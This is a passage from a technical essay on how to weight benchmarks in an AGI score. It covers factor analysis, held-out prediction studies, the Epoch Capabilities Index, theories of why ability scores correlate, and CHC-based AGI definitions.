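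Benchmark scores can't show whether increasing model size improves one general ability or many separate ones at once, because all the scores would rise together either way. No correction can give weight to memory storage while every model scores zero on it.

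## Tests of whether factors predict results on new benchmarks

Weights could reflect real abilities even if they change depending on which models are in the table. One way to check is to leave out a benchmark, estimate the factors from the others, and test how well they predict models' scores on it. Kearns did this with 19 subtasks of a single benchmark, and his factors predicted scores much better than model size did. Other researchers have tried it on tasks that differ more from one another.

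### Why prediction is a harder test than variance explained

The share of variance that factors explain measures only how well they fit the table they came from. Adding a factor can only raise that share, even if the table contains random numbers. But the added factor can make predictions for a held-out benchmark worse if it fits noise in the other benchmarks.

A first component that captures a large share of the variance doesn't guarantee good predictions either. In the earlier example, two reasoning tests correlated at 0.8 with each other and at 0.2 with a memory test, and the first component captured 63% of the variance. The best linear prediction from the other two tests explains 64% of the variance in either reasoning test, but only 4% of the variance in the memory test.

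In practice the analyst holds out some models as well as a benchmark. The analyst derives the factors from the other models' results on the other benchmarks and fits a regression that predicts those models' results on the held-out benchmark from their factor scores. The analyst then uses the regression to predict the held-out models' results. The held-out benchmark is therefore not completely new, since some models must already have been tested on it.

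The usual measure of success is out-of-sample R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the actual scores. Perfect predictions give 1, and always guessing the average score gives about 0.

### Three components and tasks outside the table

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) started this line of work with *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. A scaling law is a formula for how performance grows with the computing power used in training. Estimating one usually means training a series of models of increasing size, which they wanted to avoid by using existing models.

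Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 open models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and HellaSwag. The first principal component captured nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three captured about 97%. These figures aren't comparable with most of the earlier ones, because they centred each benchmark's scores without standardising them, which gives more weight to benchmarks with widely spread scores. HellaSwag scores ranged from 27% to 89% and TruthfulQA scores from 32% to 60%, so a component could miss most of the variation in TruthfulQA and still capture a large share of the total.

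They then predicted accuracy on other tasks with the formula

logit(accuracy) = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

where S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's scores on the three components, and the regression estimates the β values and α separately for each task. For most tasks, they fitted the formula to the 47 models trained with no more computing power than the smallest Llama 2 model, and tested it on the 30 others. This is harder than holding out models at random, because all the test models are larger than the ones in the regression.

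Other researchers had called some of the tasks "emergent", meaning that small models score near chance and larger ones suddenly succeed. The emergent tasks included unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and multiplying two-digit numbers. The components predicted the larger models' results better than training compute did. For the arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues removed GSM8K from the eight benchmarks, because its school word problems already contain arithmetic and would have made the prediction too easy.

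The method did less well on transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet. The paper suggests that its eight benchmarks don't cover the ability this task needs.

They also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The predictions were reasonably accurate, although those for GSM8K without step-by-step reasoning were somewhat off. Few studies of benchmark factors have been tested on models that didn't exist at the time of the analysis.

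The evidence is thinner for agentic tasks. Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's results on two collections of such tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, from the results of weaker models. But they held out only the top 10% of models, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard. When they held out 20% of the models on AgentBench, the predictions were somewhat too low.

### Weights that depend on the task

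Each component is a weighted sum of benchmark scores, so the formula for any task can be rewritten as a set of weights on the benchmarks themselves. Ruan and colleagues published these weights, and they vary enormously from task to task:

| Benchmark | Unscrambling words | Questions in Persian | AgentBench | AgentBoard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 1.02 | 2.08 | 2.34 | −0.10 |
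| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 5.73 | 1.13 | 0.32 | −0.55 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 1.21 | 2.89 | −0.42 | 2.28 |
| HumanEval (programming) | −0.08 | 1.55 | 2.63 | 3.36 |

Programming has the largest weight of any benchmark for both agent collections but almost none for unscrambling words. The weights for knowledge and word problems differ even between the two agent collections. The collections could require different abilities, but their data come from fewer than 30 models, so some of the differences are probably noise.

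These weights are good for predicting one task at a time, and there is no reason to expect one set to work for every task. An AGI score needs a single set, which an analyst could get by averaging the weights over many tasks. The analyst would then have to decide which tasks to include and how much each one matters, instead of deciding how much each ability matters.

Some of these weights are negative, a problem that Epoch AI's "Claudiness" component also has. Ruan and colleagues also tried non-negative matrix factorisation, which is similar to principal component analysis but allows no negative weights on the benchmarks. Its components were easier to interpret, but they overlapped and had no natural order of importance. Factor-share weighting relies on principal components being ranked by the variance they capture.

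They suggest that the first component alone could serve as a general measure of capability and even as a target for developers to optimise. It tracked progress smoothly from tiny models to very large ones, whereas a benchmark like HellaSwag levels off. But when they compared using one to four components, three gave the most reliable predictions across tasks, so a single component left out useful information.

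### Economic benchmarks and hypotheses fixed in advance

Zhu ran a more demanding test on recent models to see whether economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work, measure anything that general benchmarks miss. Zhu used data from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026, which listed 548 model configurations, each a model at a particular setting, such as high or low reasoning effort.

Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks were economic:

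- GDPval, in which judges compare models' work on professional tasks
- Terminal-Bench v2.1, a set of command-line tasks
- τ³-Banking, in which the model handles banking requests by consulting a large set of documents
- τ²-Bench, in which the model uses tools while talking to a simulated customer

Zhu set thresholds for the main hypotheses before the analysis:

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result | Met? |
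|---|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | More than 50% of common variance | 74.5% | Yes |
| That factor tracks release date | R² of at least 0.30 | 0.505 | Yes |
| Correcting for release date weakens it | Drop of at least 15 points | 14.9 points | No |
| Economic benchmarks form their own factor | All four load at least 0.40 on a factor that parallel analysis keeps | No separate factor | No |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | 95% interval above zero, and most of the four benchmarks improve | 0.019 to 0.055, three of four clearly improve | Yes, with linear methods |

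Setting thresholds in advance makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards, but the protection here is limited. Zhu saved the plan 59 minutes before downloading the scores and deposited it publicly only later. The leaderboard was already public, so some knowledge of the scores could still have influenced the plan.

Zhu acknowledges that the 15-point threshold came from a misreading. Zhu had thought that the correction for model size caused Kearns's drop from 72% to 41%. The 95% interval for Zhu's own drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points. Under the original plan of using one row per base model, the drop was 24.1 points and would have passed, but Zhu kept the failed result as the main one.

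The first factor seems clearly dominant, but its share of the common variance depends on how the analysis is done. Parallel analysis kept one factor, since the first eigenvalue was 9.53 and the second 0.91, against 1.57 for random data. The 74.5% share comes from a three-factor model, because a single factor would account for all the common variance by definition. The share rises to 90.2% with one row per base model, and to 91.8% after a logit transformation of the accuracy scores. A similar transformation lowered the share in Kearns's data, so its effect on factor shares, and on any weights based on them, can't be predicted in advance.

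When Zhu forced three factors anyway, after correcting for release date, all four economic benchmarks loaded on the same one, with loadings between 0.50 and 1.01. But so did Terminal-Bench Hard, which the study classed as scientific coding, at 0.82, and AA-Omniscience, a test of broad knowledge that penalises invented answers, at 0.69, higher than two of the economic benchmarks. Counting this factor as "economic ability" in an AGI score would partly reward factual knowledge.

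### Several factors against a plain average

For the prediction test, Zhu left out each economic benchmark in turn and predicted it from the other eleven. The configurations were split into five groups, and the factors and the regression came from four groups at a time and predicted the fifth. These are the results averaged over the four benchmarks, using the best statistical method for each predictor:

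| Predictor | Typical error, in standard deviations | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Release date and model size | 0.741 | 0.459 |
| Plain average of the other benchmarks | 0.474 | 0.771 |
| First factor only | 0.950 | 0.110 |
| Three factors | 0.433 | 0.808 |
| Three factors plus model characteristics | 0.438 | 0.800 |

The plain average did very well for a method that requires no estimated weights. Using three factors instead removed about a sixth of the remaining squared error. The improvement was about the same with one row per base model, and using two, four or five factors also improved on the average.

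Whether the three factors predicted better than the plain average also depended on the method of prediction. Ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks its coefficients to avoid fitting noise, did better with the three factors on all four benchmarks, as did a similar linear method. Random forests and gradient boosting, which make predictions by repeatedly splitting the language models into groups, did better with the plain average on all four. The random forest's squared error was roughly twice as high with the three factors as with the average. Zhu puts more weight on the linear methods because they had lower errors, which is reasonable, but the plan hadn't specified a method.

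The three factors also predicted seven of the eight other benchmarks better than the average did, so the gain is weak evidence about economic benchmarks in particular. It may arise because several of the twelve benchmarks are closely related. Terminal-Bench Hard was among the predictors of Terminal-Bench v2.1, and τ²-Bench was among the predictors of τ³-Banking. A plain average gives a closely related benchmark one eleventh of the weight, while a regression on several factors can give it more. Zhu says that removing all four economic benchmarks at once would have been a sharper test.

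These results are consistent with the finding that parallel analysis keeps only one factor, because a second dimension can be too weak for parallel analysis to keep and still improve predictions a little. For an AGI score, parallel analysis would give the general factor all the weight, while the prediction results are a modest reason to report more than one number.

### Why the first factor alone predicted so badly

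The R² of 0.110 is strangely low, because the first factor accounts for 74.5% of the common variance and should behave much like an average. Zhu does not explain this, but the study's formulas suggest a reason. The 74.5% is for the first factor before rotation, while the predictor was the first factor after an oblique rotation, which spreads general ability over three correlated factors.

The prediction test also used a version of the factor scores that ignores the correlations between factors. Its effect is to remove from each factor whatever the others could predict. With two factors that correlate at ρ, the score for factor 1 becomes

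(factor 1 − ρ × factor 2) / (1 − ρ²)

If the correlation is 0.7, a model two standard deviations above average on both factors scores (2 − 1.4) / 0.51, or 1.2. A model one standard deviation above average on factor 1 and average on factor 2 scores 1 / 0.51, or 2.0. The second model scores higher despite being worse on both factors because the formula subtracts 0.7 times the factor 2 score.

In this example, factor 1 itself would explain 85% of the variance in the sum of the two factors, but the adjusted score explains only 15%. The 15% is close to the 11% in the study, where two pairs of factors correlated at 0.67 and 0.72 after the correction for release date. The calculation assumes that estimated factor scores correlate the way the factors do, so it shows only that the explanation is plausible.

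If that is right, the bad result is evidence against rotated factor scores, not against factor weights in general. Most proposals for machine-derived weights would use an unrotated first factor or component, which Zhu didn't test as a predictor. An unrotated factor or component would probably have done about as well as the plain average, because these benchmarks are so strongly correlated that almost any positive weights give nearly the same ranking.

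These tests still provide no evidence that estimated weights for a single index beat equal weights. A plain average also did better in Maimon and colleagues' comparison with Arena ratings.

The three-factor prediction didn't have this problem, because a regression on all three scores can recover what the formula removed. Zhu notes that an ordinary regression would give identical predictions with either version of the scores. The same is true of any rotation. Predictions can therefore help an analyst choose how many factors to keep, but they can't show whether those factors are separate abilities or one general ability plus some contrasts. In the arithmetic and vocabulary example, the rotated and unrotated factors would predict equally well but lead to different weights.

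### One number for 38 benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the question of how many factors to keep by assuming that there is only one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. It applies an item response model, like the one that Sharma and colleagues fitted to single exam questions, to whole benchmarks. With a capability C for each language model and a difficulty D and slope α for each benchmark, the expected score is

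score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On this scale, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, GPT-4 should score 31% and GPT-5 should score 79%.

They fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Unlike principal component analysis, the method doesn't need every model to have taken the same tests, so it can compare models that have no benchmark in common.

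The formula weights the benchmarks implicitly. A score affects the estimate of a model's capability most when it is near 50%, where the curve is steepest. A benchmark on which the model scores 95% has about 1/28 the influence of one with the same slope on which it scores 50%. The weights therefore differ between models, so an old benchmark may count heavily for a weak model and hardly at all for a strong one. A benchmark on which every model scores zero has practically no influence.

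This works well for measuring progress over time, because models can move on to harder tests and still be scored on the same scale. It is less suitable for defining AGI, because an ability stops counting once it is solved. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, by contrast, a system that has mastered mathematics keeps its ten points.

The index fits the data fairly well, with an average R² of 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. These figures measure how well it fits the data, not how well it predicts results on a new benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can identify places from images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that companies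 optimise for different abilities.

They came closer to a held-out test when they used the index to predict time horizons, which the research organisation METR measures. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks it can complete at a given success rate. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. Combining benchmarks seems to help, but capability and time horizons both rise with release date, which probably explains part of the agreement.

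Ho and colleagues write that a single number can't fully describe AI capabilities, and that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would essentially double its weight, a problem that also affects principal components. They suggest that users choose a set of benchmarks they trust or give more weight to the ones that matter to them. This makes the index more useful, but the weights then come from the user's judgement and not from the models' scores.

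Repeatedly dropping random benchmarks gave estimated rates of progress from 0.43 to 0.64 capability units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set. The trend is therefore reliably upward, but its estimated speed depends noticeably on which benchmarks are included.

### Rating the questions before any model answers them

ADeLe rates what each question requires, so it can describe a new benchmark before any model has taken it. Factor analysis needs results from some models before it can relate a new benchmark to the existing factors. ADeLe's ratings also stay the same when another model is added to the table, and they cover questions that every model gets wrong.

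This matters for abilities like memory storage, provided that ADeLe's list includes them. Researchers could rate how much a task depends on remembering earlier sessions even if no current model can do it. But someone would still have to decide how much that ability should count towards general intelligence, because a rating only describes what a task requires.

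## Theories of why benchmark scores rise together

Factors can predict results on a new benchmark even if nobody knows why benchmark scores correlate. But using loadings as weights requires knowing why, because a loading of 0.9 means one thing if a single ability drives all the scores and another if companies improve each score separately.

Finding a general factor doesn't explain why benchmark scores rise together. As Kovacs and Conway point out in *Process Overlap Theory* (2016), an analyst can extract a factor with positive loadings on every test whenever all the tests correlate positively with each other. The general factor is therefore another description of that pattern of correlations, which is called the positive manifold.

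### A single capacity

Spearman thought that all tests draw on one capacity, a kind of mental energy. Later psychologists proposed the speed of mental processing or the efficiency of nerve transmission. None of these has won general acceptance. Kovacs and Conway consider the condition of the brain's white matter a promising candidate, but it explains only about 10% of the differences between people on the general factor.

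They also object that a factor describes differences between people, so it can't show that one person uses the same ability on two tests. Damage to one part of the brain can impair verbal ability and leave spatial ability intact, while damage elsewhere does the reverse. That is hard to explain if both depend on one ability, although defenders of the single capacity can reply that the damage affects only narrower abilities beneath it.

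If a shared capacity exists, a benchmark's loading shows how well the benchmark measures that capacity, and factor-score weights are the right ones for estimating it. But a high loading wouldn't make the benchmark's subject a more important part of intelligence.

### Overlapping sets of components

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, showed that a similar table of correlations can appear with no general ability at all. He used dice as stand-ins for small, independent components of ability. A test score was the total of the dice assigned to that test, so two tests correlated if they shared dice:

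correlation = shared dice / √(dice in first test × dice in second test)

Thomson designed ten tests that used 145 dice between them. Of these, 109 counted towards one test each, and the other 36 counted towards two to five tests. He and his students threw the whole set 36 times, once for each imaginary boy in a class.

Spearman reasoned that if a general factor exists, any two columns of the correlation table should be proportional, so the correlation between them should be 1. In the dice data, only four pairs of columns had correlations large enough for this check. The correlation between the paired columns averaged 1.04, or 1.01 on a stricter version of the check, so the dice data passed.

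The theoretical correlations from this design differed by only 0.016 on average from those of a similar design with a true general factor. Thomson estimated that telling the two apart would take more than a thousand people. Most of the leaderboard studies had far fewer than a thousand models.

He had chosen the overlaps by hand, but in later versions of the theory they are random. Suppose there are 100 independent components and each test uses 60 of them, picked at random. On average, two tests will share 36 components, because 60% of the first test's components will also be in the second. The correlation between the tests is then 36 / √(60 × 60), or 0.6. Random selection would typically shift it by about 0.04, and by less if there were more components. The tests correlate even though someone who is strong on one component is no more likely than anyone else to be strong on another.

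In general, tests that use shares p₁ and p₂ of the components have an expected correlation of √(p₁ × p₂). In a one-factor model the correlation is the product of the two loadings, so each loading must be √p. A test that uses 60% of the components has a loading of 0.77. For three tests of different breadth, the weights come out like this:

| Share of components used | Loading | Loading weight | Factor-score weight |
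|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.95 | 43% | 78% |
| 60% | 0.77 | 35% | 16% |
| 25% | 0.50 | 22% | 6% |

If Thomson is right, a benchmark's loading measures its breadth. Weighting by breadth is reasonable if the goal is an AGI score that covers as many components as possible. But a benchmark that mixes many subjects would get more weight than a narrow one just because it is a mixture, and an important but rare component would get very little.

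In *A Gaggle of g's*, Tredoux (2025) replies that Thomson's pool of components that can help with any test is just general ability divided into parts. He also argues that chance doesn't create the pattern, because someone has to assume in advance what share of the pool each test uses. He thinks Thomson's theory amounts to "no more than the commonplace that hard things require more brains to solve".

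Another objection, from the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, is that some very narrow tests have high loadings, although a narrow test should use few components. But correlations can't settle the dispute. *Measuring mental capacity* (2013) reports that the two models are statistically indistinguishable, though they have very different implications for how the brain works.

*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) tentatively suggests that the scores themselves could show whether they come from a few factors or a large pool of components. If a few factors determine the expected scores on many tests, those scores must lie on a flat surface with as many dimensions as there are factors, while a large pool of components imposes no such limit. This check would work only if everything specific to a test were random error, because stable skills specific to one test would also push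 scores off the surface.

### Abilities that strengthen one another

Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, suggest that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because they help one another develop. Better short-term memory helps a child learn better strategies, for example, and better strategies make short-term memory more efficient. The researchers borrowed equations that biologists use for species that benefit from one another:

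growth of ability i = a × xᵢ × (1 − xᵢ / Kᵢ) + a × xᵢ × M × (sum of the other abilities) / Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current level of the ability, a is its growth rate, Kᵢ is the limit it would reach without help, and M is how much the other abilities help. (M can also differ from pair to pair.) Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + M × (sum of the other abilities)

One simulation gave 1,000 people 16 abilities each and drew a limit for every ability independently, with an average of 3. With M at zero, the abilities didn't correlate. With M at 0.05, the average ability settled at about 12, the correlations were close to 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted well, even though nobody in the simulation had a general ability. One person could do well because of a high limit for memory, and another because of a high limit for language.

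In this model, an ability's loading depends on how it is connected to the others, but the loading can't show which ability helps which. Suppose mathematics and coding each gain half a point for every point of reading. The first component then gives reading 38% of the weight. If reading instead gains half a point for every point of mathematics and every point of coding, it gets 41%. Reading gets the largest weight in both cases, but training a model to read better would improve the other two abilities only in the first.

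Evidence that abilities strengthen one another is mixed. If they do so as children grow, the general factor should become stronger with age. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) looked for this in data on 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. The factor's strength rose only slightly up to about age 10, and much or all of the rise seemed to come from differences in the number of subtests at each age. The paper concludes that the data failed to confirm the theory, but notes important limitations. A comparable check on language models would measure the general factor's strength at several points during training.

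### A shared bottleneck

Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory is close to Thomson's, but the shared components are executive processes, which control attention and keep the goal in mind. Each test also uses specific processes, such as verbal or spatial ones. Because many tests need executive processes, a person who is weak in them will do badly on a wide range of tests, even with strong verbal or spatial abilities.

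In Thomson's dice model, a high number on one die makes up for a low number on another, whereas process overlap theory multiplies the chances of getting through each part of a question. If one person has a 90% chance of managing the verbal part, another has a 50% chance, and both have a 30% chance of managing the executive part, they will answer correctly 27% and 15% of the time, a gap of 12 points. If the same two people both have a 95% chance on the executive part, they will answer correctly 86% and 48% of the time, a gap of 38 points.

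The theory therefore predicts that tests correlate more strongly in groups with weaker executive processes. Krakauer found a weaker first component among newer language models, and another possible reason is that they had got past a bottleneck that held back older ones. However, he had only four models from the latest period.

In this theory, tests that depend heavily on the bottleneck have high loadings. But a process can be essential to a test and still have no effect on its loading. Kovacs and Conway describe a pattern puzzle that nobody can solve reliably without telling colours apart. Among people with normal colour vision, differences in colour discrimination explain none of the variation in scores. Among people with impaired but varying colour vision, they could explain a lot. A loading therefore reflects how the people or models tested differ, which may have little to do with what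 the task requires.

On this view the general factor results from the correlations, like socioeconomic status, which summarises income, education and occupation without causing them. Kovacs and Conway (2019) conclude that IQ should be read as an index of specific abilities. An AGI score would also be an index, with no underlying quantity for its weights to estimate, so someone would have to choose the weights to suit a purpose.

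### Explanations specific to language models

Similarities between language models could also make their scores rise together. Most are transformers, a type of neural network, trained to predict the next piece of text on overlapping collections of web pages. Krakauer argues that if the general factor comes from the shared architecture and training objective, it reflects a real common mechanism. If it comes from the shared text, or from later models being better overall, it is closer to a statistical by-product.

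A feature that every model has can't produce correlations by itself, because correlations come from differences between models. Those differences have to come from how much text, computing power and effort each company used. Shared architecture could still matter indirectly, if it is why extra computing power improves many skills at once. Shared text could matter similarly, if a model trained on more of it sees more material relevant to every benchmark. A skill that people rarely write about would then probably have a low loading, however useful it is.

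Krakauer tried to separate mechanism from by-product by checking whether the correlations that remain after removing the general factor stay the same over time. He removed the first component from scores on four benchmarks, separately for models from March 2023 to March 2024 and from April to September 2024, and correlated the remainders. Four of the six pairs kept the same sign, which he takes as evidence of real trade-offs. But all four were negative in both periods, and the other two changed sign. Given how many pairs were negative in each period, at least four had to keep their sign, and removing the first component tends to make the remaining correlations negative.

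In his five-benchmark results, the leftover correlation between competition mathematics and graduate-level science fell from 0.92 to 0.13, while the one between school word problems and graduate-level science stayed at about −0.75. He concludes that the broad split between reasoning and routine execution probably comes from the architecture and that the finer links depend on the models in the sample. The evidence for the claim about architecture is weak, because neither period includes more than eight models.

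Companies could also produce a general factor without any common mechanism, by working on every benchmark at once. Suppose a company's budget raises all its models' skills equally, and budgets account for half the variance in each score. Every pair of skills would correlate at 0.5, and each skill would have a loading of 0.71 on a general factor that reflected only budgets, even if improving one skill never helped another. Krakauer notes that AI companies optimise for known benchmarks, a feedback loop that doesn't exist in research on human intelligence.

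### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI describes two extremes, a "deep" world and a "contingent" one, in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the deep world, one ability determines how well models do at tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the contingent world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything.

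AI history has examples of each. DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. A few years later, models trained only to predict text on fairly unfiltered web pages beat specialised systems at many language tasks. Epoch AI takes the "Claudiness" dimension as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Burnell and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models tended to be worse at predicting text, which also fits poorly with the idea that developers can only raise one ability.

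Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data could be stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to buy it if general improvement were enough. But they might buy it because training on one industry's tasks improves performance in others.

An experiment could test this more directly by training a model on one skill and measuring how much others improve. Take two tests that correlate at 0.6 and have equal loadings, and train the model until its score on the first rises by one standard deviation. The simplest version of each explanation predicts a different gain on the second:

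| Explanation | Gain on the second test, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| A single capacity, which the training raises | 1.0 |
| Randomly overlapping components | 0.6 |
| Sixteen abilities that strengthen one another | 0.2 |
| Separate skills that companies improve together | 0 |

The 0.6 is the share of the second test's components that the first test also uses, assuming training improves all of the first test's components equally. The 0.2 comes from the equations of van der Maas and colleagues, with the strength of the help between abilities set to produce correlations of 0.6. Fifteen other abilities each gain 0.2, so together they gain three times as much as the trained one. Process overlap theory gives no single figure, because the result depends on whether training improves the shared bottleneck or only a specific skill.

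If training a model on one test didn't raise its score on a second, a single capacity could still underlie both scores, since the training might have taught it only that kind of question. The experiment would need several training methods and a comparison model given the same amount of extra training on ordinary text. A clear gain on the second test would be more informative, as long as the training data didn't contain similar questions.

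Epoch AI suggests another test: find an unusual benchmark that isn't in any model's training data and see whether its scores follow the general dimension. Outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, though, so they can't tell what counts as unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also tend to attract more attention, which could make them look more common than they are.

The usefulness of weights derived from language model benchmarks depends on why scores rise together. If the cause is an underlying general ability, a few benchmarks with high loadings would be enough to track it, and the exact weights would hardly matter. If the cause is companies' choices about what to develop, loadings mostly record which skills companies have paid to improve together. They would then miss any ability that nobody has paid to improve, which may include memory storage.

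## Weights taken from research on human abilities

Weights calculated from models' scores leave out any ability that no model has. Research on people avoids this problem for memory storage, because people can store new memories and differ in how well they do it. Psychologists have therefore tested this ability for decades, and it is one of the abilities in Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory. However, the theory's list of abilities does not by itself provide weights.

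### How psychologists built the CHC taxonomy

The theory is named after three psychologists. Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills people gain by learning. John Horn added more broad abilities. John Carroll arranged the results of his large re-analysis in three layers, with narrow abilities such as induction at the bottom, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning in the middle, and the general factor at the top.

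The layers come from repeating the factor analysis. The analyst starts with an oblique rotation, which groups the tests into factors that may correlate, such as several kinds of reasoning. The analyst then factor-analyses the correlations between those factors, which gives the broad abilities. If these also correlate, one more round gives the general factor. For example, if reasoning and knowledge correlate at 0.72, reasoning and speed at 0.45, and knowledge and speed at 0.40, then loadings on the general factor of 0.9 for reasoning, 0.8 for knowledge and 0.5 for speed reproduce all three correlations.

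These loadings could supply weights for an AGI score. Dividing each loading by their sum gives weights of 41% for reasoning, 36% for knowledge and 23% for speed, while factor-score weights would be 62%, 29% and 9%. Either way, the weights would come from people's test results, as the list of abilities does. But Horn, who helped develop the theory, rejected the general factor and so would not have accepted the calculation.

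Like the machine results, the human results depend on differences between individuals. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues ask what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. Nearly every adult knows the answer, so in a sample of adults the question would have almost no variance and no loading. A factor analysis of people can therefore miss abilities that everyone has, even if a machine lacks them.

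The loadings also depend on who takes the tests. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* reports that when 217 Ecuadorian adults took 11 tests, all 55 correlations were positive and one general factor emerged. Tests of word knowledge, including pronunciation, had especially high loadings. Weights based on those loadings would make pronouncing words one of the most important parts of intelligence. That may be a fair summary of how those adults differed, but it is an odd definition of general intelligence.

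Recent support for the CHC taxonomy is also less independent than it looks. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, publishers revised almost all the major individually administered intelligence tests in the late 1990s and 2000s along CHC lines, explicitly or implicitly. If a publisher writes several tests for each CHC ability, a factor analysis of the tests will probably find those abilities. Carroll's re-analysis is better evidence in this respect because it used older studies by researchers with many different theories.

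### Evidence beyond the correlations

Evidence from outside the tests could show that the factors are more than a convenient summary. Intelligence test scores predict school grades and, less strongly, job performance. Jensen found that subtests with larger loadings on the general factor usually predict grades better, which also suggests that the factor captures something useful.

This mostly supports the top layer of the taxonomy. It doesn't show that the broad abilities are the right ones, or how much each should count. Regressing school grades on all the broad abilities would give weights for predicting school grades, but an employer hiring air traffic controllers would need different ones.

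Ageing provides better evidence for separate broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) summarises research in which processing speed peaks at 18 or 19, working memory between 25 and 29, and crystallised knowledge between 60 and 70. If all three were one ability, they should rise and fall together. The exact ages are uncertain, partly because people born in different decades had different schooling.

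Brain scans separate fluid and crystallised ability less clearly. In a study of 415 adults aged 22 to 37, which Jolakoski and colleagues also cite, the brain connection patterns associated with the two abilities were strongly correlated. The researchers hadn't checked their models on another sample. Neither ageing nor brain scans can show whether speed should count for 5% or 20% of an AGI score.

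### The ten-domain definition

For Hendrycks and colleagues, an AI system counts as AGI if it at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". Versatility means breadth and proficiency means depth. Their ten domains are based on CHC broad abilities, and the scores on each are out of ten:

| Domain | What the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
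| Reading and writing | Spelling, comprehension, composition | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, working out what others believe | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing short sequences of words, sounds or images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Remembering a story or an instruction from an earlier day | 0 | 0 |
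| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing many ideas quickly, avoiding invented facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and generating images and videos | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Recognising speech, speaking naturally, keeping a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, copying, calculating and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4, and 10 of them came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero.

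The definition is a list of tasks, not a fixed dataset. Anyone can give the tasks to a system and grade the answers by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect that different people may get different totals. They also warn that companies may train on questions much like the published ones, so they recommend rephrasing the questions before testing.

These scores are now old. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only GPT-4's 27% and GPT-5's 57%. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both said that AGI had arrived, but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must explore unfamiliar environments and work out what the goal is. That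 result can't be converted into points on the ten domains, but it suggests that GPT-5's profile is a poor guide to what current systems can do.

The well-educated adult standard is also more demanding than it sounds. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, not a typical university graduate. If processing speed peaks at 18 and knowledge after 60, very few people would be at their best in all ten domains at once.

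Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten domains equally to reward breadth. That goal is sensible, but it doesn't explain the unequal weights within domains. Induction gets four points and planning gets one, and speech recognition gets four while judging music gets one. An analyst who accepts the argument for breadth could still disagree with any of these weights.

Hendrycks and colleagues also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts. The comparison implies that having no memory storage should hurt an otherwise excellent system much more than a poor one. Adding up points doesn't capture this, because a system with no memory storage loses ten points however good it is at everything else.

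### What the human data supplied and what Hendrycks and colleagues chose

Hendrycks and colleagues started from a list of broad abilities drawn from human data. They chose which abilities to include, how to divide them, how to turn human tests into tasks for machines, and how to weight and combine the results. They did not use loadings on the general factor as weights, though they could have.

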